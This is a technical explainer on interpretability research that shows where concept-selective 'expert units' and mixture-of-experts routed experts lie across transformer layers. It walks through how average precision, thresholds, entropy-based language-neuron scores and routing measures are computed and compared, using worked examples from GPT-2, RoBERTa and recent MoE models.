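# Where expert units lie in the layers of transformers and mixture-of-experts models

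## Neurons, layers and the two meanings of "expert"

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models. It is a stack of blocks that process a text in order. The blocks have the same structure, but each has its own learned weights. Researchers have found parts of trained transformers that respond to one thing in particular. Some are single neurons whose value rises on sentences about football and stays low on others. Others are much larger groups of weights that a model uses mainly for one language or one kind of text. Researchers call both "experts". Published studies appear to disagree about whether experts gather near the input, in the middle or near the output of the stack. The expert counts depend on which of a block's many numbers researchers examined, so this section starts with the block's structure.

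### One token through a block

GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 36 blocks and works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the sentence "The singer held the note", for example, "note" is one token. The model looks up the token's embedding, a list of 1,280 numbers, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The length of these lists is the embedding size, D.

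From here on, each token position has a running vector of D numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back in. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write one block as

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared channel into which all components write. The addition matters for any question about depth. A neuron in block 30 receives the sum of the embedding and everything the first 29 blocks produced, so a deep neuron that responds to a concept may only be picking up a signal that some early layer put there.

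The block has two layers, attention and feed-forward, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what each computes. For attention, which comes first, the model normalises the vector (it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift) and multiplies it by a matrix that turns 1,280 numbers into 3,840. The result is a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length D. The layer cuts each of them into 20 pieces of 64 numbers, one per attention head, and the heads run in parallel.

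Each head takes the dot product of the query at "note" with the keys at "note" and every earlier position. It divides these products by the square root of 64 and applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. If the weight on "singer" is large, information from that position reaches "note". A matrix called the output projection combines the outputs of all 20 heads into D numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream.

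Only attention moves information between positions. Before the first attention layer runs, the vector at "note" is the same in a sentence about music as in one about a message left on a door, apart from the position code, so nothing computed from that vector alone could distinguish the two senses.

The feed-forward layer, often called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. After another normalisation, one matrix widens the vector from D to 4D numbers, here 5,120. A non-linear function then acts on each number separately, which in GPT-2 leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. A second matrix narrows the result back to D. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of this layer as a set of pattern detectors. Each of the 5,120 hidden numbers reflects how well the incoming vector matches one column of the widening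 matrix, and scales one row of the narrowing matrix. The update is the sum of the scaled rows.

After block 36, one more matrix converts the finished vector into a score for every token that might come next.

### Which numbers count as neurons

The block just described contains four linear maps, each a multiplication by a learned matrix. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), which introduced the expert units discussed here, examines every number these maps output. It calls the maps A and Aproj in the attention layer and B and Bproj in the feed-forward layer.

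| Map | What it produces | Width | In GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | queries, keys and values | 3D | 3,840 |
| Aproj | output projection of attention | D | 1,280 |
| B | widened feed-forward vector | 4D | 5,120 |
| Bproj | narrowed feed-forward vector | D | 1,280 |
| Whole block | | 9D | 11,520 |

GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks of 11,520 neurons, or 414,720 in total, which matches the figure Suau and colleagues give. The same formula also matches their published figure for RoBERTa Large, a model that processes text in both directions. It has 24 blocks with D = 1,024, so the total is 24 × 9 × 1,024 = 221,184 neurons.

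Five ninths of these neurons are in the feed-forward layer and four ninths are in attention. If expert units were distributed randomly among the neurons, the feed-forward layers would still have five for every four in attention. A higher raw count in the feed-forward layers therefore shows little until one divides by the number of neurons examined.

Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" more narrowly, only for a value that has just passed through an element-wise non-linearity, and call other values "units" or "dimensions". By this definition, GPT-2 Large has 36 × 5,120 = 184,320 neurons, all in the middle of its feed-forward layers.

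Their reason for the restriction is that, without a non-linearity, the choice of intermediate coordinates is arbitrary. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, with nothing in between. One can rotate the intermediate vector with a matrix O and undo the rotation in the next step without changing the output, since xW₁O·O⁻¹W₂ = xW₁W₂. The rotation changes every intermediate coordinate, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. Applying a non-linear function to each coordinate separately means the vector can no longer be rotated freely, and features then tend somewhat to line up with individual neurons.

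By this argument, the outputs of B are the natural place to look for meaningful neurons. The case for A is weaker because, in a GPT-2 attention head, one can rotate queries and keys together without changing their dot products, and the output projection can compensate for a rotation of the values. This is a theoretical expectation, and an attention layer could still contain a selective neuron. Suau and colleagues measured all four maps, and their term "expert unit" can refer to a neuron in any of them.

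The total of 9D also belongs to a particular generation of models. Most current ones use a gated feed-forward layer, which has two widening matrices in place of one. Herbst and colleagues write its hidden vector as

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z. A neuron is then one entry of h. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, define it correspondingly as one row in each of the two widening matrices together with one column of the narrowing matrix.

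The widths used in attention have also changed. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, in which D is 4,096 and there are 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide. Queries, keys and values together are 1.5D wide, half of GPT-2's 3D. The hidden feed-forward vector is 14,336 wide, or 3.5D. A comparison of attention and feed-forward neurons therefore has to use the widths of the particular model.

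### The mixture-of-experts layer

A larger difference between the two models is that GPT-2 is dense, while Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. A dense model computes every feed-forward neuron for every token. An MoE model replaces some or all of its feed-forward layers with many parallel feed-forward networks, called routed experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The attention layers usually stay the same. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters in total and uses 13 billion for any one token.

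The mixture-of-experts (MoE) idea is older than the transformer. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces it to work from 1991, in which each expert was an entire network. A 2017 system placed an MoE layer between two recurrent layers. GShard (2020) and Switch Transformers (2021) then moved the MoE layer to the transformer's feed-forward position, where it has mostly stayed.

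A small component called the router chooses the experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard router in open-weight models as a single linear map that gives each expert one score. Consider a layer with four experts that runs two of them per token (k = 2), and suppose the vector at "note" gets these scores:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
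|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router score | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| After softmax | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Runs? | yes | no | yes | no |

The layer runs experts 3 and 1, skips the other two, and outputs 0.64 times expert 3's result plus 0.24 times expert 1's. This is the formula in Fedus and colleagues' review. Mixtral chooses the two experts first and then applies the softmax to their scores only, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The ratio between the weights is the same in both methods, but the overall size of the update differs.

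The next token in the sentence may go to a different pair. The next MoE layer has its own router and its own experts, and "expert 3" there is an unrelated network with the same index.

Without a constraint, a router can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts, leaving the others untrained. Designers commonly add a balancing penalty to counter this. In *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), each expert's share of tokens is multiplied by its average router probability, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of these products. It grows as tokens concentrate on fewer experts. Because the penalty depends on totals over many tokens, an expert can receive an ordinary number of tokens overall and still get most of them from one kind of text.

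Dai and colleagues also changed the layer in two ways that many later models adopted. First, they split each expert into several smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them, keeping the amount of computation the same. With 16 experts and k = 2, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and raising k to 8 gives over 4.4 billion possible sets. Second, they set aside a few shared experts, which the layer runs on every token regardless of the router's scores. In the example above, a shared expert would be a fifth network whose output the layer always adds. Shared experts are meant to store knowledge useful for all tokens, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it.

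Experts per layer now range widely, as the configurations that Yoon and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues list make plain:

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Chosen per token | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 |

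Larger systems have more experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports 256 routed experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. Some models don't have an MoE layer in every block. Fedus and colleagues found in 2022 that the most common practice was to replace every other feed-forward layer with an MoE layer, while some designs replaced every fourth layer, replaced all of them, or put more MoE layers near the end. When only some blocks have MoE layers, a plot of routed experts against depth has gaps because of the model's design.

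### Expert units and routed experts

Expert units are neurons that researchers identify in a trained model, and nothing in the architecture marks them out. Suau and colleagues feed the model sentences that contain a concept and sentences that do not, then use average precision to score how well each neuron's value alone separates the two groups. A neuron that scores above a set threshold is an expert unit for that concept. Different concepts have different expert units, though the sets can overlap, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer units.

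A routed expert exists before training starts, because an engineer specified it, and it is far bigger than a single neuron. Mixtral has 256 routed experts, eight in each of 32 layers, and each contains 14,336 hidden neurons. They are called "experts" because designers hope they will specialise, or just by convention, and whether they do is an open empirical question. Dai and colleagues argue that with only 8 or 16 experts per layer, the tokens sent to any one expert are likely to cover diverse kinds of knowledge. Jiang and colleagues looked for subject specialists in Mixtral's first, middle and last layers and saw no obvious pattern by topic.

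Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, trained matched models of about 500 million parameters with and without shared experts, then replaced the learned router with random choice one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this harmed the model with shared experts much less than the model without them, which suggests that the shared experts contributed most in those layers and that the choice of routed experts mattered less.

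A routed expert consists of neurons, any of which may itself be an expert unit. Measuring such a neuron takes extra care, because it has no value on tokens that the router did not send to its expert. When Herbst and colleagues tested neurons inside routed experts, they kept only the tokens that had reached that expert. The router has already sorted these tokens to some extent, so the neuron's task is easier than it would be in a dense model.

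The main questions about expert units are how deep they lie, whether they are more common in feed-forward or attention layers, and, crucially, how both answers change as the selectivity threshold rises. Suau and colleagues used a strict threshold and found concepts mostly in shallow layers. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) found most expert units in deep layers with a lenient threshold, and more in earlier layers with a strict one.

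Routed experts in these models all sit in the feed-forward position, so the remaining question is at which depths the router sends one language, subject or type of input mainly to the same few experts. This has to be judged against perfectly even use. In that case each expert would receive a share k/N of all tokens, where k is the number of experts chosen per token and N is the number of routed experts in the layer. That share is 25% in Mixtral but only 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An expert that handles a quarter of all French tokens would therefore be getting its even share in Mixtral, but four times its even share in Qwen3.

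## How expert units are found and counted layer by layer

To plot expert units against depth, researchers choose sentences, reduce each neuron's response to one number per sentence, score the neuron, set a threshold and count the neurons that pass in each layer. Two studies of the same model can produce different plots if they differ in any one of these steps.

### Scoring one neuron

Take the word "note" in its musical sense as the concept. Suau and colleagues call the sentences that contain it positive and the others negative. A neuron produces one value per token. In "The singer held the note" the values might be 0.2, 1.1, 0.4, −0.3 and 4.1. Suau and colleagues keep only the maximum, 4.1, so that a sentence of any length yields a single number. Here are such maxima for two invented neurons on six sentences:

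| Sentence | Musical note? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singer held the note. | yes | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| He played a wrong note on the cello. | yes | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| The last note faded away. | yes | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| The band left the stage early. | no | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| She parked behind the bakery. | no | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| It rained all week. | no | −0.2 | 0.4 |

We then sort the sentences by each neuron's value, highest first. For neuron 1, the order is positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative. At each positive sentence, we compute the precision, the share of sentences down to that point that are positive. For neuron 1, these precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and their mean, the average precision (AP), is 0.92. For neuron 2, the positives come second, third and fifth, so the precisions are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, and the AP is 0.59. AP is also the area under the precision-recall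 curve, where recall is the share of all positives found so far. A neuron that ranked every positive above every negative would have an AP of 1.

With a threshold τ of 0.9, neuron 1 is an expert unit for the musical note and neuron 2 is not, but lowering τ to 0.5 makes both neurons expert units.

Six sentences are far too few in practice. Three positives can fall among six ranks in 20 ways, one of which gives a perfect score, so a neuron unrelated to the concept has a 1-in-20 chance of scoring perfectly. About 20,700 of GPT-2 Large's 414,720 neurons would do so by luck. Suau and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 sentences of each kind, enough to make an AP near 1 by luck practically impossible. To test how much the result depends on the choice of sentences, Fedzechkina and colleagues redrew them eight times for a set of concepts in GPT-2. The sets of expert units from different draws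 overlapped by about 0.8 (units in both sets divided by units in either), and using more than 300 positive sentences raised the overlap only slightly.

Taking the maximum over tokens works well for a concept that a single word can reveal, but less well for a language, because French text should look French at nearly every token. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, therefore averaged over tokens before computing AP. Taking the maximum also favors long sentences, which have more chances of a high value, so if positive sentences run longer than negative ones, even an unselective neuron gains some AP. It also misses a neuron that marks a concept by a sharp drop, since the sentence's maximum then comes from some other token.

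The choice of negatives matters at least as much. None of the negatives in the table contains the word "note", so a neuron that responds to the word in any sense would get a perfect score. Suau and colleagues chose similar negatives for their easier "sense" concepts. For their "homograph" concepts, every negative contains the same word with another meaning, such as a note left on a door, so a neuron that detects only the word itself can't separate the positives from the negatives. This difference is relevant to the depth of expert units because the word's identity is available before the first attention layer, but its context is not.

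Scoring the neurons of an untrained network gives a sense of how much wording alone contributes to the scores. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, did this for a multilingual model with random weights and found the highest-scoring neurons concentrated in the first layer. They attribute this to wording shared by the positive sentences, since random weights encode nothing about meaning.

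Negatives can also contain the concept by accident. Fedzechkina and colleagues took their negatives from sentences written for other concepts, and a sentence about cats may mention dogs. When they doubled the negative set from 1,000 to 2,000, the expert sets became less stable at high thresholds. One explanation they offered was that some negatives contained the concept.

### What a threshold means on different data

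Chance AP, the AP of a neuron that ranks sentences at random, is the share of positives in the data. Fedzechkina and colleagues settled on 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences. With those numbers, roughly 400 in every 1,400 sentences up to any point in a random ranking will be positive, so precision and AP both stay near 0.29.

This rule holds for large sets, but with three positives among six sentences, random rankings average 0.65 rather than 0.5, because a positive that lands at the top by chance raises the score a lot. Neuron 2 scored 0.59, slightly below the random average, but still passed a threshold of 0.5.

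Kojima and colleagues had 500 texts in each of six languages, so for any one language chance is 500/3,000, or 0.17. Riemenschneider and Frank set 1,000 negatives against 100 to 1,000 positives, depending on what was available for the concept, which puts chance anywhere from 0.09 to 0.5. The table converts two common thresholds into the fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score:

| Positives / negatives | Chance AP | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
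|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 500 / 2,500 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 400 / 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A strict threshold means nearly the same thing on all four data sets, but the meaning of a lenient one varies. On balanced data, about half of all neurons unrelated to the concept pass τ = 0.5. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat 0.5 as the line between a positive and a negative association with a concept, but on their data a neuron with an AP of 0.4 is still better than chance. Their lenient expert units are weak detectors, but they perform well above chance.

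The ratio of positive to negative sentences also changes the score of a good detector. For example, a neuron might exceed some cut-off on 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones. Its precision at that cut-off is 0.90 on balanced data, 0.78 with 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, and 0.47 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, although it separates the two groups equally well in all three cases.

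### Three ways to draw a layer profile

Once every neuron has an AP for every concept, there are several ways to turn the scores into a plot against depth. Imagine three layers of 5,000 neurons each and a single concept:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with AP above 0.5 | 40 | 200 | 600 |
| Units with AP above 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Where the top 4 units lie | 3 | 1 | 0 |
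| Where the top 840 units lie | 40 | 200 | 600 |
| At least one unit above 0.5? | yes | yes | yes |
| At least one unit above 0.95? | yes | yes | no |

Fedzechkina and colleagues count the units above τ in each layer and average the counts over concepts. With the invented numbers, this average rises with depth at τ = 0.5 but falls at τ = 0.95 in the same model, because the layers have different mixtures of weak and strong detectors.

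Another method fixes the number of units instead of the threshold. Riemenschneider and Frank rank all feed-forward neurons by AP, take the top 500 for each concept, and plot where they lie. This avoids the problem of chance AP, since a ranking needs no threshold. However, because every concept gets 500 units, the plot cannot show whether a concept has many good detectors or none, and the 500th unit may detect its concept very well or poorly. A fixed number is also stricter in a larger model. The top 1,000 units, which Kojima and colleagues use, are 0.45% of the neurons they examined in XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, but 0.05% of those in Llama 2 13B.

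Suau and colleagues plot a third measure, the number of concepts each layer has "acquired". A layer has acquired a concept if it holds at least one unit with an AP of 0.95 or more, so a layer with 60 expert units for football counts the same as a layer with one. At a low threshold, such as 0.5 in the invented example, the profile is flat because nearly every layer has at least one unit that passes.

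### Width and the five-ninths baseline

The at-least-one rule favours wide layers. Suppose each neuron passes with probability p = 0.0005, independently of the others. A layer of n neurons then holds at least one expert unit with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In GPT-2 Large, the attention output projection and the narrowed feed-forward vector each have n = 1,280 neurons, and the probability that at least one of them is an expert unit for a given concept is 0.47. The probability is 0.85 for the queries, keys and values (n = 3,840) and 0.92 for the widened feed-forward vector (n = 5,120). The widest map would therefore appear to acquire about twice as many concepts as the narrowest, even though every neuron is equally likely to be an expert unit.

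Solving the formula for p corrects for width, but only approximately, because neurons in one layer often respond to the same things and are not independent. Dividing by width would make the widest map look half as dense as the narrowest, because it is four times as wide but acquires only twice as many concepts. When expert units are very rare, the distortion is simpler because the probabilities are almost exactly proportional to width. With p at 0.00001, they are 0.013 for the narrowest map and 0.050 for the widest.

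A plain count of units above τ can be corrected by dividing it by the number of neurons examined, which gives the per-unit rate. If this rate were the same everywhere, GPT-2's feed-forward layers would hold five ninths of the expert units, the same as their share of the neurons.

The baseline share of feed-forward neurons depends on the model. Kojima and colleagues list neuron totals for eight models, and those for XGLM and BLOOM fit the GPT-2 formula of 9D neurons per block. Llama 2 7B has 1,359,872 neurons over 32 blocks, or 42,496 per block. That matches four attention outputs of 4,096 numbers each, two feed-forward vectors of 11,008 and one of 4,096, so the feed-forward share is 61% instead of GPT-2's 56%. Studies that examine no attention neurons, such as Riemenschneider and Frank's, don't need this baseline.

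Dividing each layer's count of expert units by the layer's width changes how feed-forward layers compare with attention layers, but not the shape of either type's profile across depth. Block 3 and block 30 of GPT-2 Large each have 5,120 neurons in their expanded feed-forward layer, so dividing by width scales both counts equally. A missing width correction therefore cannot explain a disagreement over whether expert units lie early or late in such a model.

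### Scale, order and layer normalisation

AP depends only on how a neuron's values rank the sentences, so multiplying all the values by ten or adding five to them leaves it unchanged. This is useful for comparing layers, since typical values may be much larger in one layer than in another. With a measure based on average activation, that difference in size would look like a difference in selectivity.

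Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, found that the selection method mattered. They selected neurons for each language in two ways, by how often a neuron is positive and by its mean value, then set the selected neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing neurons chosen by frequency mainly affected their own language, while removing those chosen by mean value also affected others. For example, removing the Indonesian neurons chosen this way made the model worse at predicting Spanish text.

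Layer normalisation complicates the point about rescaling, because GPT-2 normalises each token's vector separately, by a factor that varies between tokens. Suppose two tokens have mean-zero vectors whose components along a neuron's weights are 6 and 4. If the vectors' standard deviations are 3 and 1, the components after normalisation are 2 and 4, so their order is reversed. An AP computed on the raw residual stream can therefore differ from one computed on a neuron that receives the normalised vector, even if both measure the same direction.

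Suppose an early layer writes a concept signal of fixed size into the residual stream, and later layers add a lot of unrelated material. The signal is still there at block 30, but normalisation divides it by a larger standard deviation, so it contributes less to each neuron's value. The neurons there may then have a lower AP for the concept than neurons near the source. The output projection and the narrowing matrix write back into the stream, and their outputs are measured without normalisation, so the size of these outputs can vary freely from block to block. AP is unaffected by a difference in scale that all tokens in a layer share, whichever map the neuron belongs to.

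### Measures for languages, outputs and routers

For languages, many studies use a different score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced. For each neuron and each language k, they compute pₖ, the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron's value is above zero. They divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to one, and take the entropy:

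p′ₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₗ)

LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

If a neuron is positive on 60% of French tokens, 10% of Spanish and 10% of Chinese, its normalised shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and its LAPE is 0.74. Equal shares would give log 3, or 1.10, and a neuron positive in only one language would score zero. Lower values mean a neuron is more language-specific, so Tang and colleagues keep the lowest 1% of neurons.

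Entropy alone would also select neurons that are almost never active. Shares of 0.6%, 0.1% and 0.1% give the same entropy of 0.74. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which keeps the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, gives this as the reason for a second condition: in at least one language, the neuron's activation probability must reach the 95th percentile of all such probabilities in the model. Tang and colleagues report a cut-off of 0.515 for Llama 2 70B, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron positive on 20% of French tokens and on no others has the lowest possible entropy but would not qualify.

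Because Tang and colleagues fix the percentage of neurons selected in advance, a LAPE profile, like a top-k profile, shows where the most specific neurons lie but not how many specific neurons exist. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also requires the neuron to have a dominant language.

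LAPE uses only the sign of a neuron's value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) criticises it for this and instead compares whole distributions, by measuring the area shared by two languages' activation curves. With this method, 63–72% of the neurons identified as specific to English had a negative average value on English text, so a count of positive values misses them. Other distances based on the shape of the curves gave nearly the same neurons, while distances that also depend on the scale of the values gave different ones.

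The sign is also informative only at some points in the network. In a gated feed-forward layer, the gate is positive about 25% of the time, and that rate varies between languages. The product of the gate and the second widened vector is positive about half the time in every language, so its entropy is always near the maximum. When neurons were chosen by the activation probabilities of this product instead of the gate, their selectivity fell by 74–90%. Two studies that report LAPE can therefore differ because one measured the gate and the other the product.

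An attribution score begins at the other end, with the model's output. Take a prompt, the correct next token and a neuron whose value on that prompt is v. Raise the neuron from zero to v in small steps, and at each step find the gradient, the rate at which the token's probability changes with the neuron. The attribution score is

v × (average gradient between 0 and v)

For one neuron, with the prompt held fixed, the score is the probability of the correct token when the neuron has its normal value v, minus the probability when the neuron is set to zero. If those probabilities are 0.40 and 0.31, the score is 0.09. The score measures the neuron's influence on one answer, so researchers need many prompts before they can attribute a concept to the neuron. Tang and colleagues rejected most methods that identify neurons directly because they require too much computation.

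Routed experts need other measures, because what varies is whether the expert runs at all. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, use two. They average the router's probabilities over all tokens of an input, which gives each expert i an importance qᵢ, and summarise how unequal these are with the Gini coefficient, a measure best known from statistics on income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ| / (2E Σₖ qₖ)

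where E is the number of experts. Four experts with importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Equal importances give 0, and if one of the four took everything the result would be 0.75. A high value shows that a layer relies on few experts for this input but not that it relies on different ones for another input. An expert that is busy on every kind of text raises G without being specialised.

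Xu and colleagues therefore also compute routing frequency, the share of tokens for which the router selects an expert, on two kinds of data. They count an expert as a mathematics expert if its frequency on mathematics problems exceeds its frequency on general instructions by more than 0.3. For images against text they lowered the threshold to 0.2, because 0.3 left too few experts, so the numbers of mathematics and image experts are not directly comparable. A fixed threshold is also hard to meet in a model that runs only a small fraction of its experts on each token. If a model runs 8 of 128 experts, an expert selected for 6.25% of general tokens and five times that share of mathematics tokens has a difference of 0.25, which falls short of 0.3.

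### Three meanings of specificity

Authors describe units as "specific" or "specialised" on the strength of any of these measures, but the measures can disagree about the same neuron.

A neuron with high AP for a concept separates that concept from a given set of negatives, but it may also detect any number of other concepts. In RoBERTa Large, Suau and colleagues compared the top 1% of units for "chair" in the sense of a seat with the top 1% for "table" as furniture. Of the units in either set, 46% were in both. A neuron in both sets may have high AP for several pieces of furniture.

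Conversely, a neuron that responds to very little can have a low AP. Suppose a neuron has a high value only on the word "goalkeeper", which appears in 40 of 400 football sentences and none of the 1,000 negatives. It ranks those 40 first and the rest at random, so its AP is about 0.41. This is below even the lenient threshold of 0.5, although the neuron is extremely specific in terms of the number of concepts it responds to.

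A neuron can have a high AP for a language without having low entropy over languages. If its values are around 5 on Japanese text and around 2 on text in six other languages, it separates Japanese perfectly and has an AP of 1. But it is positive on every token of all seven languages, so its LAPE is the highest possible. A neuron can also have low entropy over languages and respond to all subjects alike. Any claim that specific neurons lie at a certain depth therefore needs to include the measure used to identify them. Published results on language neurons mostly use entropy, while the concept results for GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia use AP.

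### Detection is not causation

AP compares a neuron's value with the input, not with the model's output, so a neuron can have a high AP without affecting what the model produces. Its outgoing weights may be tiny, or many other neurons may carry the same information, in which case the model loses nothing if one of them is switched off. The neuron might also respond to something that merely accompanies the concept in the chosen sentences, such as talk of concerts when the concept is musical notes.

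Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the link by fixing a concept's best units at their average value when the concept is present, then generating text. With the top 80 units for "bird" fixed in GPT-2 Large, text that began "Once upon a time" went on to mention wings and chickens. With 200, the text degenerated into repeating the word "bird". Setting expert units to zero, however, did not remove the concept. This could be because other units also encode it, or because zero is not necessarily a unit's usual value when the concept is absent.

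They also tested whether a higher AP means a stronger effect, by forcing units in groups of 30 after the prompts "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that". The top 30 units for "man" and "woman" raised the probability of "he" and "she" the most. The effect tended to weaken further down the ranking, but it rose again for units ranked 121 to 150 in one case and 91 to 120 in the other. AP is a reasonable guide to which units influence the output, but some influential units rank well below the top.

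Kojima and colleagues forced the 1,000 units with the highest AP for a language, the 1,000 with the lowest, or both, and counted how often the model then wrote in that language. In BLOOM-1b7, the share of Chinese output was 6% without intervention, 1% when the top units were forced and 89% when the bottom units were forced. A unit with a very low AP has a value that falls on Chinese text, which is as informative as a value that rises. Counting only units above an AP threshold leaves these units out.

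An intervention also needs a control, since pushing any thousand neurons far from their normal values may do damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaced the value of each neuron specific to one language with its average over the other languages. Prediction error on the affected language, measured as negative log-likelihood, rose by 1.198. It rose by 0.013 when random neurons were moved equally far relative to the spread of their own values. Both sets had the same number of neurons in each layer, so the choice of layers cannot explain the difference.

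## GPT-2 and RoBERTa: concept experts in shallow layers

In 2020, Suau and colleagues scored the neurons of ten transformers on 1,641 concepts and found that most of the neurons that detected a concept well were near the input. Earlier work on image networks had found single filters that respond to objects such as trees or doors, and the team wanted to know whether language models have similar neurons. Three of the models were different sizes of GPT-2, which generates text from left to right. The other seven were encoders, which process text in both directions: two BERT models, DistilBERT, three versions of RoBERTa, and XLM.

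### Sense and homograph concepts

Each concept in the study is one meaning of one noun, as listed in WordNet, a lexical database that gives every sense of a word its own code. The sentences for each concept come from a collection described in *Just “OneSeC” for Producing Multilingual Sense-Annotated Data* (Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli, 2019). Words in the collection were tagged with their senses automatically, on the assumption that a word has only one sense within each Wikipedia category. Suau and colleagues kept the senses with more than 100 sentences, which left 1,344 "sense" concepts and 297 "homograph" concepts.

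The word "chair" appears in both groups. In GPT-2 Large, the best neuron for each of its two meanings has an AP above 0.99 when the negatives are sentences collected for other words. The best neuron for telling a professor's chair from the kind people sit on reaches only 0.80.

The labels are imperfect, and the team calls them weak. If a word's sense depends on the category of its article, the two sets of sentences in a homograph concept probably also differ in general subject. A neuron that responds to academic topics could then separate professorships from furniture without responding specifically to the word "chair". According to the appendix, the team excluded sentences tagged for the same word from the negatives for sense concepts, but untagged uses could remain. "Time", "year", "use" and "work" each have a sense among the lowest-scoring in GPT-2 Large, as one would expect if common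 words often appeared in the negatives.

The number of positive and negative sentences also varies between concepts, from 100 to 1,000 of each, so chance AP varies too. With 1,000 positives and 100 negatives, chance AP would be 0.91, and a score of 0.95 would be unimpressive. Suau and colleagues say they used more negatives than positives in their 2022 paper, which takes its sentences from the same source. If they also did so in 2020, chance AP was always below 0.5, and a score of 0.95 was at least 90% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

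Lower scores are harder to compare. For one homograph concept, two senses of "surprise", the best of GPT-2 Large's 414,720 neurons has an AP of 0.29. That would be worse than random on balanced data, so there must have been far fewer positive sentences than negative ones. This imbalance can't by itself skew the comparison between layers, because every layer is scored on the same sentences for a given concept.

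### What the layers acquired

A layer acquires a concept if at least one of its neurons reaches an AP of 0.95. "Layer" here means one of the four maps in a block, so GPT-2 Large has 144 layers and RoBERTa Large has 96.

In both models, shallow layers acquired more sense concepts than deep ones, and the number fell more steeply with depth in GPT-2 Large. Homograph concepts were instead spread across the layers, with few in the first blocks.

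The appendix lists the best AP for every concept in GPT-2 Large, which makes it possible to see how many concepts each profile rests on:

| GPT-2 Large | Sense | Homograph |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts tested | 1,344 | 297 |
| Best neuron reaches 0.95 | 1,216 | 28 |
| Best neuron reaches the stricter threshold | 202 | 10 |

The sense profile is based on 90% of the concepts tested. The homograph profile for GPT-2 Large is based on only 28 concepts across 144 layers, so its shape is much less certain. The scarcity of homographs in the first blocks is still plausible, because telling two meanings apart requires context, while the keyword alone may be enough to detect a sense concept.

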